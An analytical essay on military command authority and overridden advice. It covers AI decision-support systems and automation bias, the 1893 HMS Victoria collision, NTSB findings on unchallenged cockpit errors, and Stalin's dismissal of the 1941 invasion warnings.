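# Unchecked Authority and Ignored Advice in Military Command, from Human Staffs to AI

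## What command authority is, and what it means to override advice

The US Army manual *Mission Command* (2019) defines command as the authority that an officer lawfully exercises over subordinates because of rank or assignment. A headquarters can study a problem and a committee can discuss it, but one named officer holds this authority, gives the order, and answers for it. The officer usually hears advice first and may decide against it. This right to decide after hearing advice is the final say, and every commander has it, from a captain with a hundred soldiers to a head of state.

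The arrangement fails when the commander is mistaken and nobody can say so. Human advisers have faced this problem for as long as armies have had staffs, but some of the advice now comes from software. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that most such military systems are still in development, but Ukraine, Israel and the United States have used some in war.

Imagine a colonel who commands a brigade of several thousand soldiers. Software in her command post lists three ways to stop an enemy column that is crossing a river, and ranks an artillery strike on the crossing site first. She reads the list, asks an officer about ammunition, and sends her reserve battalion to a road junction, an option the software did not list. The day before, the software recommended moving a fuel depot, and she left it where it was. Tomorrow she will decide how to defend a bridge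 before anyone has opened the program. In four months, she has never changed a decision because of the software's advice. No rule requires her to follow it. She knows the ground, has fought this enemy before, and trusts her own reading of both.

To override a recommendation is to decide against it, whether it came from a person or a machine. The colonel practises blanket override, which means she decides on her own judgment and the machine's recommendation has no influence on the result. Her plan will still sometimes match the software's by coincidence. An officer who practises selective override departs from the recommendation only for a specific reason, such as a report that the software has not received.

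### The chain of command and the staff

The colonel is partway down a chain of command, the line of officers along which orders travel down and reports travel up. A general above her gives the brigade its task, and she gives tasks to the battalion commanders below her. She can delegate to them the authority to make certain decisions without asking her, but she cannot delegate her responsibility. The US Army holds a commander solely responsible for what subordinates do with delegated authority.

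The colonel's staff is outside this line of command. Staff officers specialise in areas such as intelligence, operations or supply. They gather information, work out options, help subordinate units and keep neighbouring headquarters informed. They may recommend that a battalion move, but the colonel decides whether to order it unless she has delegated that decision. The software does staff work, and its recommendations have the same standing as a staff officer's.

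Armies want one person in charge partly so that their units coordinate. If the artillery and the infantry must agree between themselves when the shelling stops and the advance begins, a misunderstanding can kill their own soldiers. The US Army's *FM 3-0 Operations* (2022) says that cooperation may produce coordination, but that giving a single commander the required authority is the most effective way to achieve it. The manual gives clear responsibility as another reason for a single commander, because dividing responsibility for an objective creates misunderstandings under the stress of combat.

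Speed is another reason for command authority. The US Marine Corps' *MCDP 6* (1996), a manual on command that is still in force, describes a trade-off between uncertainty and time. A commander can nearly always learn more by waiting, but meanwhile the old information goes out of date and the enemy acts. Speed matters only relative to the enemy, and a small lead can be decisive if a force exploits it repeatedly. Someone therefore has to end the discussion while a decision can still be useful.

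None of these reasons depends on the person in charge knowing best. An army could accept all of them and still expect its commanders to know less than their advisers about most subjects. The US Army says of its own commanders that no single person is ever well enough informed to make every important decision in combat.

### Mission command and detailed command

Because one person cannot decide everything, armies must decide how much to leave to subordinates. Under detailed command, the superior prescribes the method and expects subordinates to follow it exactly. The US Marine Corps describes this as an attempt to remove uncertainty, in which information flows up to the one place where decisions are made and explicit orders flow back down. The process is slow, works poorly when conditions change suddenly, and breaks down when communications fail, but it suits procedural or technical tasks.

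Under mission command, a commander states the aim and leaves the method to subordinates, who must be competent to choose it. The commander accepts that much will remain uncertain and relies on the people closest to events to adjust. American doctrine traces the idea to Prussian reforms of the nineteenth century, and the US Army's manual illustrates it with a letter of April 1864 from Ulysses Grant to William Sherman. Grant told Sherman to break up the Confederate army opposite him and to damage the enemy's resources as deep inland as he could. He would set the task, he wrote, and "leave you free to execute it in your own way". Grant still asked Sherman to send him his plan as early as possible.

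Mission command and detailed command are the ends of a spectrum, and commanders move along it. An air assault needs tight control because aircraft must land troops in an exact sequence, while the pursuit of a retreating enemy needs much less. NATO's definition of mission command combines centralised intent with decentralised execution. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* criticises this definition as too easy to satisfy, because subordinates carry out the orders even in the Russian system, the usual example of detailed command. On that reading, mission command is distinct only if subordinates also get to decide.

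When the colonel rejects the software's plan, she may be declining advice or disobeying an order, depending on what the general has told her. Suppose the general has ordered her to keep the enemy north of a certain line and left the method to her. The artillery strike the software proposes is then advice, and she may decline it. If the general has ordered that same strike, she is disobeying an order when she sends her reserve south instead.

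Software can also shift an army along the spectrum without anyone ordering it. Theo Lipsky, an army captain who teaches at West Point, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute that if commanders at every level consult the same model, the army has centralised its thinking in that model, even though each officer formally remains free. He expects a lieutenant to find it hard to contradict a machine with a reputation for dispassionate calculation, even when a sergeant on the ground can see it is wrong. By contrast, *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* suggests that armies with a long habit of delegation could use the same tools to give junior leaders more support. Lipsky's worry depends on officers deferring to the machine, which the colonel plainly does not do.

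### The final say and the checks on it

A commander can have the final say and still be under a good deal of supervision. Authority is unchecked when nobody can question a decision beforehand, block it, record it or review it afterwards.

The mildest check is that someone may question the decision before it takes effect. In its manual, the US Army explicitly asks subordinates to share ideas that contradict those of higher-ranking officers, without fear of reproach. It also admits that such candour is impossible unless commanders enable it. This is a weakness, because the check then depends on the person it is supposed to restrain. The colonel's operations officer can tell her that the road junction is the wrong place, but whether he objects again will depend on how she responds.

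A stronger check requires a second person's consent before an order takes effect. This can stop a bad decision, but it causes delay and makes it somewhat less clear who is responsible, so armies cannot use it for everything. A weaker form takes less time. Under the US Army's version of mission command, subordinates report what they intend to do and proceed unless their commander forbids it, so silence counts as consent.

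Designers of military software also use consent, but they usually require the software to get it from a person. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for the Brazilian armed forces, requires human approval of any recommendation that could affect weapons or operational systems. This requirement lets a person stop a bad recommendation but doesn't prevent them from rejecting a good one.

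Recording and reviewing a decision cannot change it, but can change later ones. A reviewer needs to know what advice the commander heard as well as what she ordered. With a human staff, this is often hard to establish because people give advice aloud and remember it differently afterwards. Software can store every recommendation with the time and the data behind it. The Brazilian proposal requires each recommendation to come with a justification that a reader can trace to its sources. The justification is meant to help the commander decide whether to accept the advice, but the same record would also let the general compare the colonel's decisions with the recommendations over four months.

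The last check is that someone can remove the commander. A superior officer can relieve the colonel, so she has reason to take seriously questions and reviews she might otherwise ignore. This check works only if the superior learns how she makes decisions. A head of state has no superior officer, so removal depends on elections, courts or a legislature, and in some states none of these can remove the leader.

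By this standard the colonel's authority is checked. Her officers can object, and the general can ask for her plans or replace her. A staff officer she ignores can repeat the warning, put it in writing or take it to the general, but a software recommendation stays on the screen unless somebody has designed the system to pass it on.

### What a decision-support system does

A decision-support system is software that gives a commander assessments or recommendations and leaves the decision to a person. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates the first ones to the 1970s. Those ran on intricate decision trees that programmers wrote by hand, while newer systems learn patterns from large volumes of data. They combine reports from satellites, drones, radar and intercepted messages into one picture of the situation, and they generate, evaluate and rank possible courses of action.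 Some only combine reports. A commander who ignores one of these is setting aside an account of the facts, while the colonel is setting aside a plan.

The tools therefore influence attacks well before anyone fires. *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), says the systems increasingly shape how armed forces plan attacks, assess their effects and anticipate harm. Ukraine uses Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to pool sensor data and recommend actions, and the American equivalent, the Maven Smart System, was used heavily against Iran in 2026.

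One example of an output is the course of action produced by software in DASH, a series of US Air Force experiments. Given a set of targets and the available aircraft and weapons, the software specifies which aircraft to send, how to group them and what routes to fly, accounting for fuel, time and risk. In the second experiment, human staff produced three such plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds (Breaking Defense, 2025). Not all of the software's plans would have worked. The US Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reported that the software was about as accurate as the human teams, and that in one case a single adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90.

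The third experiment, in September 2025, favoured the machines more strongly. According to the US Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the best software produced plans in under a minute, and 97 percent of them were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met the standard. This compares the best of several tools with typical human performance. Air Force training also does not usually cover the scenario used, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). That may have lowered the human score. A valid plan is one that could work, and the percentages do not show which valid plan would better serve the commander's purpose.

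Still, the gap is large, and the change from one experiment to the next matters for anyone in the colonel's position, because an opinion formed on last year's version of a tool may not apply to the current one.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

One way people misjudge a machine's advice is automation bias, which means relying on the machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues describe two forms. In an error of omission, the user fails to act because the system raised no alarm. For example, a watch officer sees dust on the horizon but does nothing because the screen is clear. In an error of commission, the user acts on a wrong output, sometimes despite contrary evidence in plain view. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 finding by Lyell and Coiera that people made more of these errors with automation that was consistently very accurate than with automation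 whose accuracy varied. This is likely because users stop checking for errors when a tool is almost always right.

Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's output even though it is more reliable than the alternative. It gets less attention in debates about military AI than excessive trust does. Kahn and colleagues attribute this partly to current systems' plausible but false outputs, which invite too much trust, and partly to people's tendency, found in psychology research, to blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. They argue that aversion can do just as much damage as excessive trust.

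Automation bias and algorithm aversion are opposite errors, but a person can be free of both. Each is a mismatch between how much a person relies on a machine and how accurate the machine actually is. An officer who relies heavily on an excellent tool therefore has no automation bias, and one who ignores a poor tool has no algorithm aversion. Identifying either error requires knowing the tool's accuracy as well as the officer's behaviour. A single bad outcome is little evidence of either, since a reliable system sometimes errs and an unreliable one is sometimes right.

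The colonel's alternative to the software is her own judgment, which also varies. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) considers a similar commander, who watches an adversary mobilise and must choose between deciding everything herself and handing part of the analysis to a system whose workings she cannot inspect. The paper treats judgment as something that a person uses up. A veteran may decide quickly and well from experience while a novice labours over the same choice, but either may become so tired that the sound decision is to sleep. The colonel's instinct about the road junction might therefore deserve more trust than the software on her first morning in the field and less on her fifth without rest, yet her policy is the same for both.

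## HMS Victoria, 1893: officers who saw the danger and obeyed

On 22 June 1893 the British battleship *Camperdown* rammed and sank the *Victoria*, flagship of the Mediterranean Fleet, during a peacetime exercise off Tripoli in what is now Lebanon. The fleet's commander, Vice-Admiral Sir George Tryon, had ordered the turn that brought the two ships together. He and 357 others died. Some of his officers had seen that the ships did not have enough room to turn, and had told him so about an hour before the collision.

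### The order and the geometry

Tryon wanted to reverse the fleet's course and anchor it in two columns close together. He led the starboard column in *Victoria*, and his second-in-command, Rear-Admiral Albert Markham, led the port column in *Camperdown*. Each leading ship was to turn through half a circle towards the other column, and the ships behind would follow it. According to H. W. Wilson's *Ironclads in Action*, Tryon set the columns six cables apart, or 1,200 yards. Each flagship's turning circle was about 800 yards across.

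A ship that turns through half a circle finishes one diameter to the side of where it began. If the columns start a distance D apart and each turning circle has diameter d, the gap between them after the turn is D − 2d.

| Distance between columns | Room the two turns need | Gap left |
|---|---|---|
| 6 cables (1,200 yards) | 1,600 yards | 400 yards too little |
| 8 cables (1,600 yards) | 1,600 yards | none |
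| 10 cables (2,000 yards) | 1,600 yards | 400 yards |

If two ships six cables (1,200 yards) apart began turning toward each other at the same time and followed perfect circles, they would be bow to bow and 400 yards apart after a quarter turn. They would meet after turning 120 degrees, which takes about three minutes at eight knots. Tighter turns would not have made the manoeuvre safe. *Camperdown*'s navigator told the court martial that she could have turned in less than 600 yards by using her screws as well as her helm, but two 600-yard turns would still take up all the space between the ships.

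Three officers raised the problem with Tryon. When he explained the plan, his navigating officer, Staff Commander Thomas Hawkins-Smith, suggested eight cables, and Tryon agreed. But at 2.20 p.m. he ordered six. His flag lieutenant, who carried the order, went back to ask whether he meant it, and Tryon told him to leave it at six. *Victoria*'s captain, Maurice Bourke, reminded Tryon that the ship's turning circle was 800 yards across.

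Hawkins-Smith later testified that the manoeuvre needed about ten cables, according to the South Canterbury Times' report *The Victoria Courtmartial*. He may have worked this out after the collision, but if he believed it on the day, he gave his admiral a milder warning than he thought the facts justified.

### Markham's hesitation

At 3.28 p.m. *Victoria* hoisted the signals for the turn. Under the signalling procedure, any captain could withhold his consent by leaving his answering pennant halfway up. Kent explains in *Flag Signalling at Sea* that a ship raised this pennant halfway to show that it had seen a signal, and all the way once its captain had understood the order and was ready. The flagship then hauled the signal down, which told everyone to act.

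Markham told his flag lieutenant that the manoeuvre was impossible and kept his signal at the halfway position. In response, Tryon hoisted *Camperdown*'s identification pennants, which the rest of the fleet could see. Kent describes this as a standard rebuke for slowness. Tryon also asked by semaphore what Markham was waiting for.

Accounts differ about Markham's answer. Wilson writes that Markham replied that he did not quite understand the signal, but that *Victoria* never received the message. The court martial found that he had intended to send his doubts by semaphore but never did. By then he had thought that the order might be safe if Tryon led his own column wide, round the outside of Markham's, and he signalled that he was ready.

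Markham does not seem to have been confident. His navigator testified that Markham, *Camperdown*'s captain and the navigator himself all thought the turn impossible. A New Zealand newspaper printed the navigator's account in a cable also headed *The Victoria Courtmartial*. In that account, Markham said "We have got to do it; Tryon means it" while sending his crew to collision stations.

As the ships swung towards each other, Bourke asked Tryon three times for permission to tighten the turn by reversing one of *Victoria*'s screws before Tryon agreed. Bourke admitted to the court that he could have reversed the screw without orders, and said he would have done so if Tryon had not been present. *Camperdown*'s ram struck *Victoria* about 12 feet below the waterline, and *Victoria* capsized about 13 minutes later.

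### What the court martial decided

The navy tried *Victoria*'s survivors at Malta that July. The court attributed the collision to Tryon's order and cleared Bourke and the crew. It regretted that Markham had not signalled his doubts, but held that it would be "fatal to the interests of the service" to blame him for carrying out the directions of a commander-in-chief who was present.

A fleet in close formation depends on ships acting together as soon as the signal flag comes down. If courts could punish officers for obeying, each captain would have to decide whether an order was sound before he moved. The argument against punishing them is stronger when the commander is present. A distant admiral may not know about a new hazard, so a captain who departs from his orders may be doing what the admiral would want. Tryon, however, could see the same ships as Markham and had just repeated his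 demand.

The prominent naval officers Lord Charles Beresford and Admiral of the Fleet Sir Geoffrey Phipps Hornby defended obedience in a joint letter. They wrote that Markham could have refused and saved the ship, but would then have faced a court martial without sympathy, because nobody would have known that he had prevented a disaster. They concluded that unconditional obedience was the only workable principle. Their example also shows a drawback of that principle, since an officer who rightly refuses an order prevents the disaster that would have proved him right.

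The Admiralty in London was harder on Markham, ruling that the signal did not justify his belief that Tryon would circle round him. In the Commons, the MP Gibson Bowles objected that the signal had ended with the words "preserving the order of the Fleet" (Hansard, *The Loss of the Victoria*). He read this to mean that the starboard column should still be to starboard afterwards, which would require one column to pass outside the other. The minister gave no answer. But Markham admitted at the trial that he had never seen such a manoeuvre, and *Victoria*'s helm signals showed that the ship was turning as sharply as possible.

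Markham arguably had Tryon's written permission to disobey. Shortly before the fleet sailed, Tryon had circulated a memorandum, which The Spectator quoted that July. If obeying an order literally would cause a collision with a friendly ship, captains were to avoid the danger and, if they could, achieve the order's purpose in some other way. The Spectator still thought it impossible to blame Markham, because he was entitled to believe that Tryon knew what he was doing. The memorandum protected an officer who was sure that his admiral had blundered, but Markham had persuaded himself that Tryon might not have.

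### An admiral who wanted initiative

Tryon died because his officers obeyed him, although he had tried to make captains less dependent on orders. He thought the navy relied too heavily on detailed signals, which would fail in the smoke and confusion of battle. Under his "TA" system, named after the flags that announced it, captains followed the flagship's movements without waiting for further signals or acknowledging them, an approach close to mission command. The historian Andrew Gordon gives Tryon a central place in *The Rules of the Game*, his study of British naval command before and during the Battle of Jutland in 1916. Traditionalists used the collision to discredit the TA system, and the navy entered the First World War still dependent on precise orders.

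Tryon habitually kept his intentions to himself so that his captains would learn to handle surprises, which probably made his officers even less likely to speak up. Captain Noel, who commanded another ship in the fleet, testified that the admiral's manoeuvres were often obscure but never dangerous, according to the newspaper report *The Naval Disaster*. Officers used to this had some reason to assume that a baffling order was safe in a way they had not yet worked out.

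Bourke said that Tryon "hated people who agreed with him" and was always glad to discuss a manoeuvre once it was over. But Bourke had never known him to consult anyone beforehand, and thought that arguing against a direct order was a different matter. Discussion afterwards could improve later exercises, but it came too late to stop a dangerous manoeuvre.

Tryon's order was more likely a mistake than another of his tests, in which, some writers have suggested, he expected Markham to find the safe way round. He had agreed that eight cables was the right distance, and after the collision he said on the bridge that it was entirely his fault. Navy General Board, a naval history site, describes the theory that he confused the radius of the turning circle with its diameter. This fits the 1,200 yards he ordered, which is exactly 400 yards for each ship plus a final gap of 400. But nobody knows for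 certain why he insisted on that distance.

### The authority gradient

Psychologists and accident investigators use the term "authority gradient" for a difference in rank or standing that makes a subordinate reluctant to challenge a superior. It can silence people who have no reason to fear the kind of punishment that kept Stalin's advisers quiet in June 1941. Bourke would have risked little by reversing a screw, and he said that only Tryon's presence had stopped him.

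The gradient can make a subordinate feel that he has no right to press an objection, and it can also make him doubt the objection because a more experienced person disagrees. These effects are hard to separate. The doubt is often reasonable, since senior officers usually know more, but it was less reasonable off Tripoli, where anyone who knew the ships' turning circles could calculate the danger.

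Most of the captains thought the turn was dangerous unless *Victoria* passed outside *Camperdown*. Noel asked the flagship to repeat the signal and, by his own account, hoped to the last that Markham would disobey. An officer who knows that others have seen the same danger can leave it to them to challenge the order.

Refusal was still possible. Tryon had ordered the same turn during exercises in 1890, and the officer in Markham's position prevented it by withholding his acceptance of the signal until it was too late to turn. Markham also withheld his acceptance at first, but gave in when Tryon rebuked him in front of the fleet.

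The colonel who overrides her software also has an authority gradient in her own command post. Suppose her operations officer thinks the software is right about the river crossing. To say so, he has to contradict a superior who has rejected the software's advice for four months, so he may soften his own advice or decide that she has seen something he missed. Her distrust of the software can then deprive her of some of her staff's honest opinions as well.

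### Failures to challenge in airline accidents

One shipwreck cannot show how often subordinates stay silent. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looked for the problem in airline cockpits in *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994). A captain and a first officer usually take turns flying, and the one not flying is supposed to watch the other and point out mistakes. The NTSB examined 37 accidents from 1978 to 1990 that it had investigated in depth and in which it had found the crew's actions to be a cause or contributing factor.

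The captain was flying in 30 of the 37 accidents, or 81 percent, although captains fly about half of ordinary flights. Captains sometimes keep difficult landings for themselves, so the NTSB set aside 22 accidents in which bad weather, taxiing or a late change of control might explain the imbalance. The captain was flying in 13 of the other 15. If captains flew half of such flights, chance alone would put them at the controls in 13 or more of 15 accidents about four times in a thousand.

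The imbalance is therefore probably real, but reluctance to challenge a captain is only one possible explanation. Captains may also make worse decisions when they are busy flying. In a NASA simulator experiment, captains took longer to decide to shut down a faulty engine when they were flying. The NTSB drew no conclusion from the imbalance.

It also found that in 31 of the 37 accidents, or 84 percent, a crew member failed to notice or challenge someone else's error. It counted 70 such failures, 54 of them by first officers. In 53 of the 70, the NTSB had named the unchallenged error as a cause of the accident.

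The 84 percent figure is weak evidence of how often crews stay silent, because the study has no matching figure for flights that landed safely. If captains made 1,000 dangerous errors, first officers challenged 900 of them, and every challenge worked, all the resulting accidents would come from the other 100. An investigator who read only the accident files would find a failure to challenge every time, even though first officers had challenged 90 percent of the errors.

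A comparison within the accidents avoids part of this problem. Crews failed to challenge 28 of 51 errors of tactical judgment, such as continuing a landing that the pilot should have abandoned, but only 11 of 73 procedural errors, such as missing a checklist. The authority gradient would predict this difference, since the NTSB thought a first officer might worry that questioning a decision would look like questioning the captain's authority. However, 20 of the 28 were failures to act, which are harder to spot and offer no obvious moment to speak up. Crews also failed to challenge 13 of 19 errors of situational awareness, such as descending too early, and in those cases both pilots may have lost track of where they were.

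The NTSB could not tell whether a silent first officer had missed an error or had seen it and said nothing. The *Victoria* evidence is better on this point because the officers testified that they had seen the danger.

The NTSB did have a comparison for one factor. In 7 of the 16 accidents with records, or 44 percent, the captain and first officer were on their first flight together. Data from four airlines suggested that this was true of only about 3 to 11 percent of ordinary flights. The airline data came from a single month in 1993, after all the accidents, but the difference is large. A NASA simulator study also found that crews who had recently flown together made fewer serious errors. New partners may find it harder to challenge each other, or may just coordinate less well.

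### Training crews to speak up

Airlines responded with crew resource management, which trains crews to share information and question one another's decisions. It grew out of NASA research in the late 1970s. *Effects of Flight Crew Role Assignment* recounts that this research linked several jet accidents to failures of leadership, communication and coordination. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance describes three parts: classroom teaching, regular simulator practice in which crews watch recordings of themselves, and reinforcement by instructors and managers during ordinary work.

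In 1994 many airlines offered such programmes voluntarily, and the NTSB urged the FAA to make the full version compulsory. It also wanted crews to get more practice in challenging errors. In some simulator sessions the flying pilot makes no serious mistake, so the other pilot has nothing to correct. The NTSB therefore proposed that the flying pilot sometimes make one on purpose, and judged this worth the risk that pilots might pick up bad habits. It also recommended that captains practise receiving challenges as well as making them. Neither Tryon nor his officers had practised this kind of exchange.

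The case for trying the training is stronger than the evidence that it prevents accidents. The FAA, drawing on its own research and NASA's, reported that crews' attitudes improved after the first course but tended to return to their earlier level without repeated practice. Even a lasting improvement in classroom attitudes would not show that a first officer will interrupt a captain during a bad landing. The GAO's *Human Factors*, a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that pilots' performance helped cause about 30 percent of the major-airline accidents that the NTSB investigated in detail from 1983 to 1995. Better crew performance might affect accidents of this kind, but the figure does not measure how many the training prevents.

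American airline travel became safer as the training spread. Passenger deaths fell from 0.42 per million boardings in 1970–78 to 0.18 in 1986–88. But aircraft and air traffic control improved over the same years, and fatal accidents were already so rare that a few more or fewer could change the rate considerably.

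## Stalin in June 1941: a leader whom advisers feared to contradict

Germany attacked the Soviet Union before dawn on 22 June 1941, along the border from the Baltic to the Black Sea. The two countries had signed a non-aggression pact in August 1939, and the Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin, did not believe that Hitler would break it that summer. German forces soon encircled hundreds of thousands of Soviet troops and destroyed much of the Soviet air force on the ground. An officer who challenged Stalin risked his life, not just the rebuke or court martial that an officer who challenged Tryon off Tripoli had risked.

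### The warnings

Stalin had plenty of warning that Germany would invade. In a 2006 review of David Murphy's book *What Stalin Knew*, the CIA historian Donald Steury cites a count of 87 separate, credible warnings in 1940 and 1941. In June 1940 Ivan Proskurov, then head of Soviet military intelligence, predicted that Germany would start preparing an invasion as soon as France surrendered. Winston Churchill wrote to Stalin the same month about Germany's growing power over Europe, and again in 1941 with solid intelligence. According to Gateway to Russia's *Did Stalin know Germany was going to attack the USSR?*, Stalin took the first letter as an attempt to divide him from Germany. On 17 April 1941 a Soviet intelligence officer in Prague reported that the attack would come in the second half of June. His source was a senior German officer posing as chief engineer at the Skoda works. Stalin dismissed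 the report as an English provocation.

Some evidence of the coming invasion was visible without spies. Bar-Joseph (2018), in *Response to Geoffrey Roberts, Stalin, Trump, and the Politics of Narcissism*, points to thousands of signs that close to four million enemy soldiers were deploying along the border. German aircraft made hundreds of reconnaissance flights over Soviet territory, and Stalin ordered his forces not to shoot them down. The Presidential Library's *June (before June 22)*, a list of Russian archive documents, includes several warnings from the last three days before the invasion. The Soviet envoy in Hungary reported that Germany and its allies were preparing to attack. Security officials reported that German and Italian embassy staff were leaving in a hurry, and a telegram from Sofia gave 21 or 22 June as the date of the attack.

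Filipp Golikov, who replaced Proskurov in July 1940, passed much of the military intelligence on to Stalin but gave him reasons to discount it. On 20 March 1941 he sent Soviet leaders a survey that listed likely directions for a German attack between 15 May and 15 June. But he also wrote in it that most agents' reports of a war that spring came from British and American sources who wanted to damage Soviet relations with Germany, and he advised treating talk of a spring war as disinformation. By May he had reported that the number of German divisions on the border had risen from 70 to 107, yet he forecast that Germany would next attack the British in Gibraltar, North Africa and the Near East.

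### The report of 17 June

The best-known warning came from Harro Schulze-Boysen, an anti-Nazi officer at the German Air Ministry. In mid-June he told his Soviet contact in Berlin that preparations for the attack were complete. Vsevolod Merkulov, the Soviet state security chief, sent this report to Stalin, who summoned him and Pavel Fitin, the head of foreign intelligence, to the Kremlin on 17 June.

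In *Soviet Intelligence in World War II*, a translation of memoirs he wrote in 1970, Fitin (2015) says that they meant to defend their information but were nervous, because anyone who displeased Stalin could end up in an unenviable position. Stalin did not offer them seats. When he remarked that Germany was apparently planning to attack, they said nothing. Three days earlier, the newspapers had printed an official statement that Germany was observing the pact. Stalin then asked what kind of man the source was, and Fitin replied that the source was well informed and that there was no reason to doubt him. After a long pause Stalin said, "Disinformation! You are free to go."

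Stalin also wrote a note on the report, telling Merkulov that the source was a "disinformer" and, in obscene language, where Merkulov could send him. The Russian historian Kirill Anderson describes the note in an interview, *Stalin ignores warnings of invasion*.

After the meeting, Fitin began to wonder whether his agent was mistaken, much as Markham had persuaded himself that Tryon might have a safe plan. He and Merkulov telegraphed Berlin for an urgent check, but Germany attacked before they had an answer.

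Fitin remembered the Berlin message as naming 22 June, but in the text that Merkulov forwarded on 17 June, the source warned only that a strike could come at any time. Fitin was writing nearly thirty years later and may have merged two messages. The difference matters because a leader who wants to wait can more easily put off acting on a warning that has no date.

### What the purges taught

Fitin got his job because of the purges. In 1938 and 1939 the Soviet authorities recalled almost all of their foreign intelligence chiefs to Moscow, and imprisoned or executed many of them. To fill the gaps, the Communist Party drafted about 800 educated members, including Fitin, and gave them six months' training. He joined the foreign department in October 1938 and was running it by May 1939. The purges therefore left the service with less experience as well as less candour. *Stalin and the German invasion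 of Russia 1941* (Haslam, 2000) says that Moscow had no contact with its agents in London throughout 1940.

Stalin's regime also shot five of Golikov's predecessors in military intelligence, at least one of them, Proskurov, after Golikov took over. Proskurov was a decorated bomber pilot who often told Stalin unwelcome things. He reported that the Red Army was unprepared for its war against Finland, and when the war went badly he rejected Stalin's claim that poor intelligence was to blame. Stalin dismissed him in July 1940. The secret police arrested him on 27 June 1941, five days into the invasion he had predicted, and shot him that October.

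By June, officers could see that Proskurov had argued with Stalin and lost his post to Golikov, who had no experience of intelligence. Proskurov's execution came too late to influence what anyone reported before the invasion. Golikov prospered and eventually became a marshal. Bar-Joseph quotes his 1965 admission: "I distorted intelligence to please Stalin because I feared him." Stalin was dead by then, and fear was probably the most sympathetic excuse available, so the admission does not settle Golikov's motives. But Georgy Zhukov, the chief of the General Staff, wrote much the same about himself. He said that if he had ignored Stalin's orders against deploying the army, he would have gone straight to "Beria's basement", the cells of the secret police chief.

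Fear explains only part of the failure. Fitin told Stalin to his face that the source was sound. Zhukov and the defence commissar, Semyon Timoshenko, thought war highly likely and had been asking for precautions since May. Stalin refused almost all of them until the day before the attack, when he allowed a few. Steury concludes that the intelligence services served Stalin well and that he alone was responsible for ignoring them. Fear probably did more harm after Stalin had refused, because nobody dared to keep pressing him or to prepare without his permission.

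### The case for Stalin

Stalin had a reasonable argument that Hitler would not attack in 1941. Britain was still undefeated, so invading the Soviet Union would leave Germany fighting on two fronts. Stalin thought Hitler would avoid that mistake, but Hitler made it. The historian Gabriel Gorodetsky, whose book *Grand Delusion* Haslam reviews, describes a rational and level-headed Stalin who trusted this reasoning more than his agents in the field.

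The warnings also disagreed about the date. Each time a predicted date passed without an attack, Stalin had a little more reason to discount the next one. Some of these predictions may have been right when agents sent them, since Hitler had ordered his forces to be ready by 15 May and postponed the invasion after deciding to attack Yugoslavia. Even the correct date could be a guess. The *Analytical List of Documents* from captured German diplomatic files shows that by 24 April, about a week before Hitler settled on the date, the British ambassador in Moscow was predicting war on 22 June.

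Germany also worked hard to mislead Stalin. Murphy's book reprints two letters in which Hitler claimed that he was moving troops east to protect them from British bombing and to hide his preparations for invading Britain. He promised "on my honor as a head of state" that he would not attack the Soviet Union. Steury acknowledges that some may doubt the letters are genuine, but finds them hard to dismiss. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, German deception also encouraged the belief that Hitler would issue an ultimatum before attacking, which would have given Stalin time to negotiate.

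Stalin had grounds to distrust Churchill, because Britain had an obvious motive to provoke a war between Germany and the Soviet Union. Anderson adds that some of Stalin's own military intelligence reports described the warnings as British provocations. But Golikov, who was in charge of those reports, later admitted to distorting intelligence to please Stalin. The reports may therefore have repeated Stalin's own suspicions, and they are poor evidence that the intelligence was really ambiguous.

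Roberts (2018), in *Stalin, Trump, and the Politics of Narcissism*, defends Stalin on similar grounds and adds that other Soviet leaders made the same mistake. Bar-Joseph replies that those leaders had not seen all the intelligence, regarded Stalin as a genius and were afraid of him. He also notes that British trickery could not explain why German troops were massing along the border. His best evidence is that Zhukov and Timoshenko, who shared Stalin's wish to delay the war until 1942, disagreed with him and concluded that it was coming. Haslam doubts that Stalin was level-headed at all, because Stalin had killed many of his own officers and spies while Hitler was preparing to dominate Europe.

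An army on alert is useful whichever week an attack comes, so uncertainty about the date is a weak reason to refuse precautions, even if it can justify doubting any single warning. Stalin feared that an alert would give Hitler an excuse to attack. This was a real risk in early spring, when war might still have been avoidable. By mid-June, the German army was already in position, and waiting was far riskier than an alert.

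### How Stalin and Hitler changed

In 1941 Stalin had generals executed for retreating. The following May his forces attacked near Kharkov with more than twice as many men as the Germans, and lost. By the middle of 1942, according to *Stalin and his generals*, he had learned to listen to differing opinions before reaching his own conclusion. Although he could still have had any of his commanders shot, he set them a task and let them decide how to achieve it, as Grant had with Sherman. Other accounts date the change to that autumn, during the battle for Stalingrad.

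Hitler moved in the opposite direction. He took direct command of the German army in December 1941, when a Soviet counter-offensive was driving it back from Moscow, and he removed several senior generals. In September 1942 he also took charge of an army group in the Caucasus from his headquarters in Ukraine. On 24 September he dismissed Franz Halder, chief of the army's General Staff, telling him that his nerves were worn out and that the General Staff needed educating in fanatical faith.

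The Soviet Union won partly because it had more men and tanks, not only because Stalin began to listen to advice and Hitler stopped. Halder's advice had not always been good. On 3 July 1941 he wrote in his diary that Germany had probably won the Russian campaign within two weeks. Better advice might not have restrained Hitler anyway. In 1942 he told the Finnish commander, Marshal Mannerheim, that he would have called anyone crazy who told him the Soviets had 35,000 tanks, but that he would have invaded even if he had known.

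Hitler grew confident in the late 1930s, when his generals thought several of his gambles too risky and he was proved right often enough to trust his own judgment over theirs. In the ChinaTalk interview *CCP Wartime Decisionmaking* (2025), Tyler Jost, a political scientist at Brown University, warns against judging leaders by single outcomes. A leader can win a bet that had a 5 percent chance of success, but one who keeps making such bets will eventually lose. A colonel who has successfully overridden her software for four months should ask whether her decisions were sound or she was lucky.

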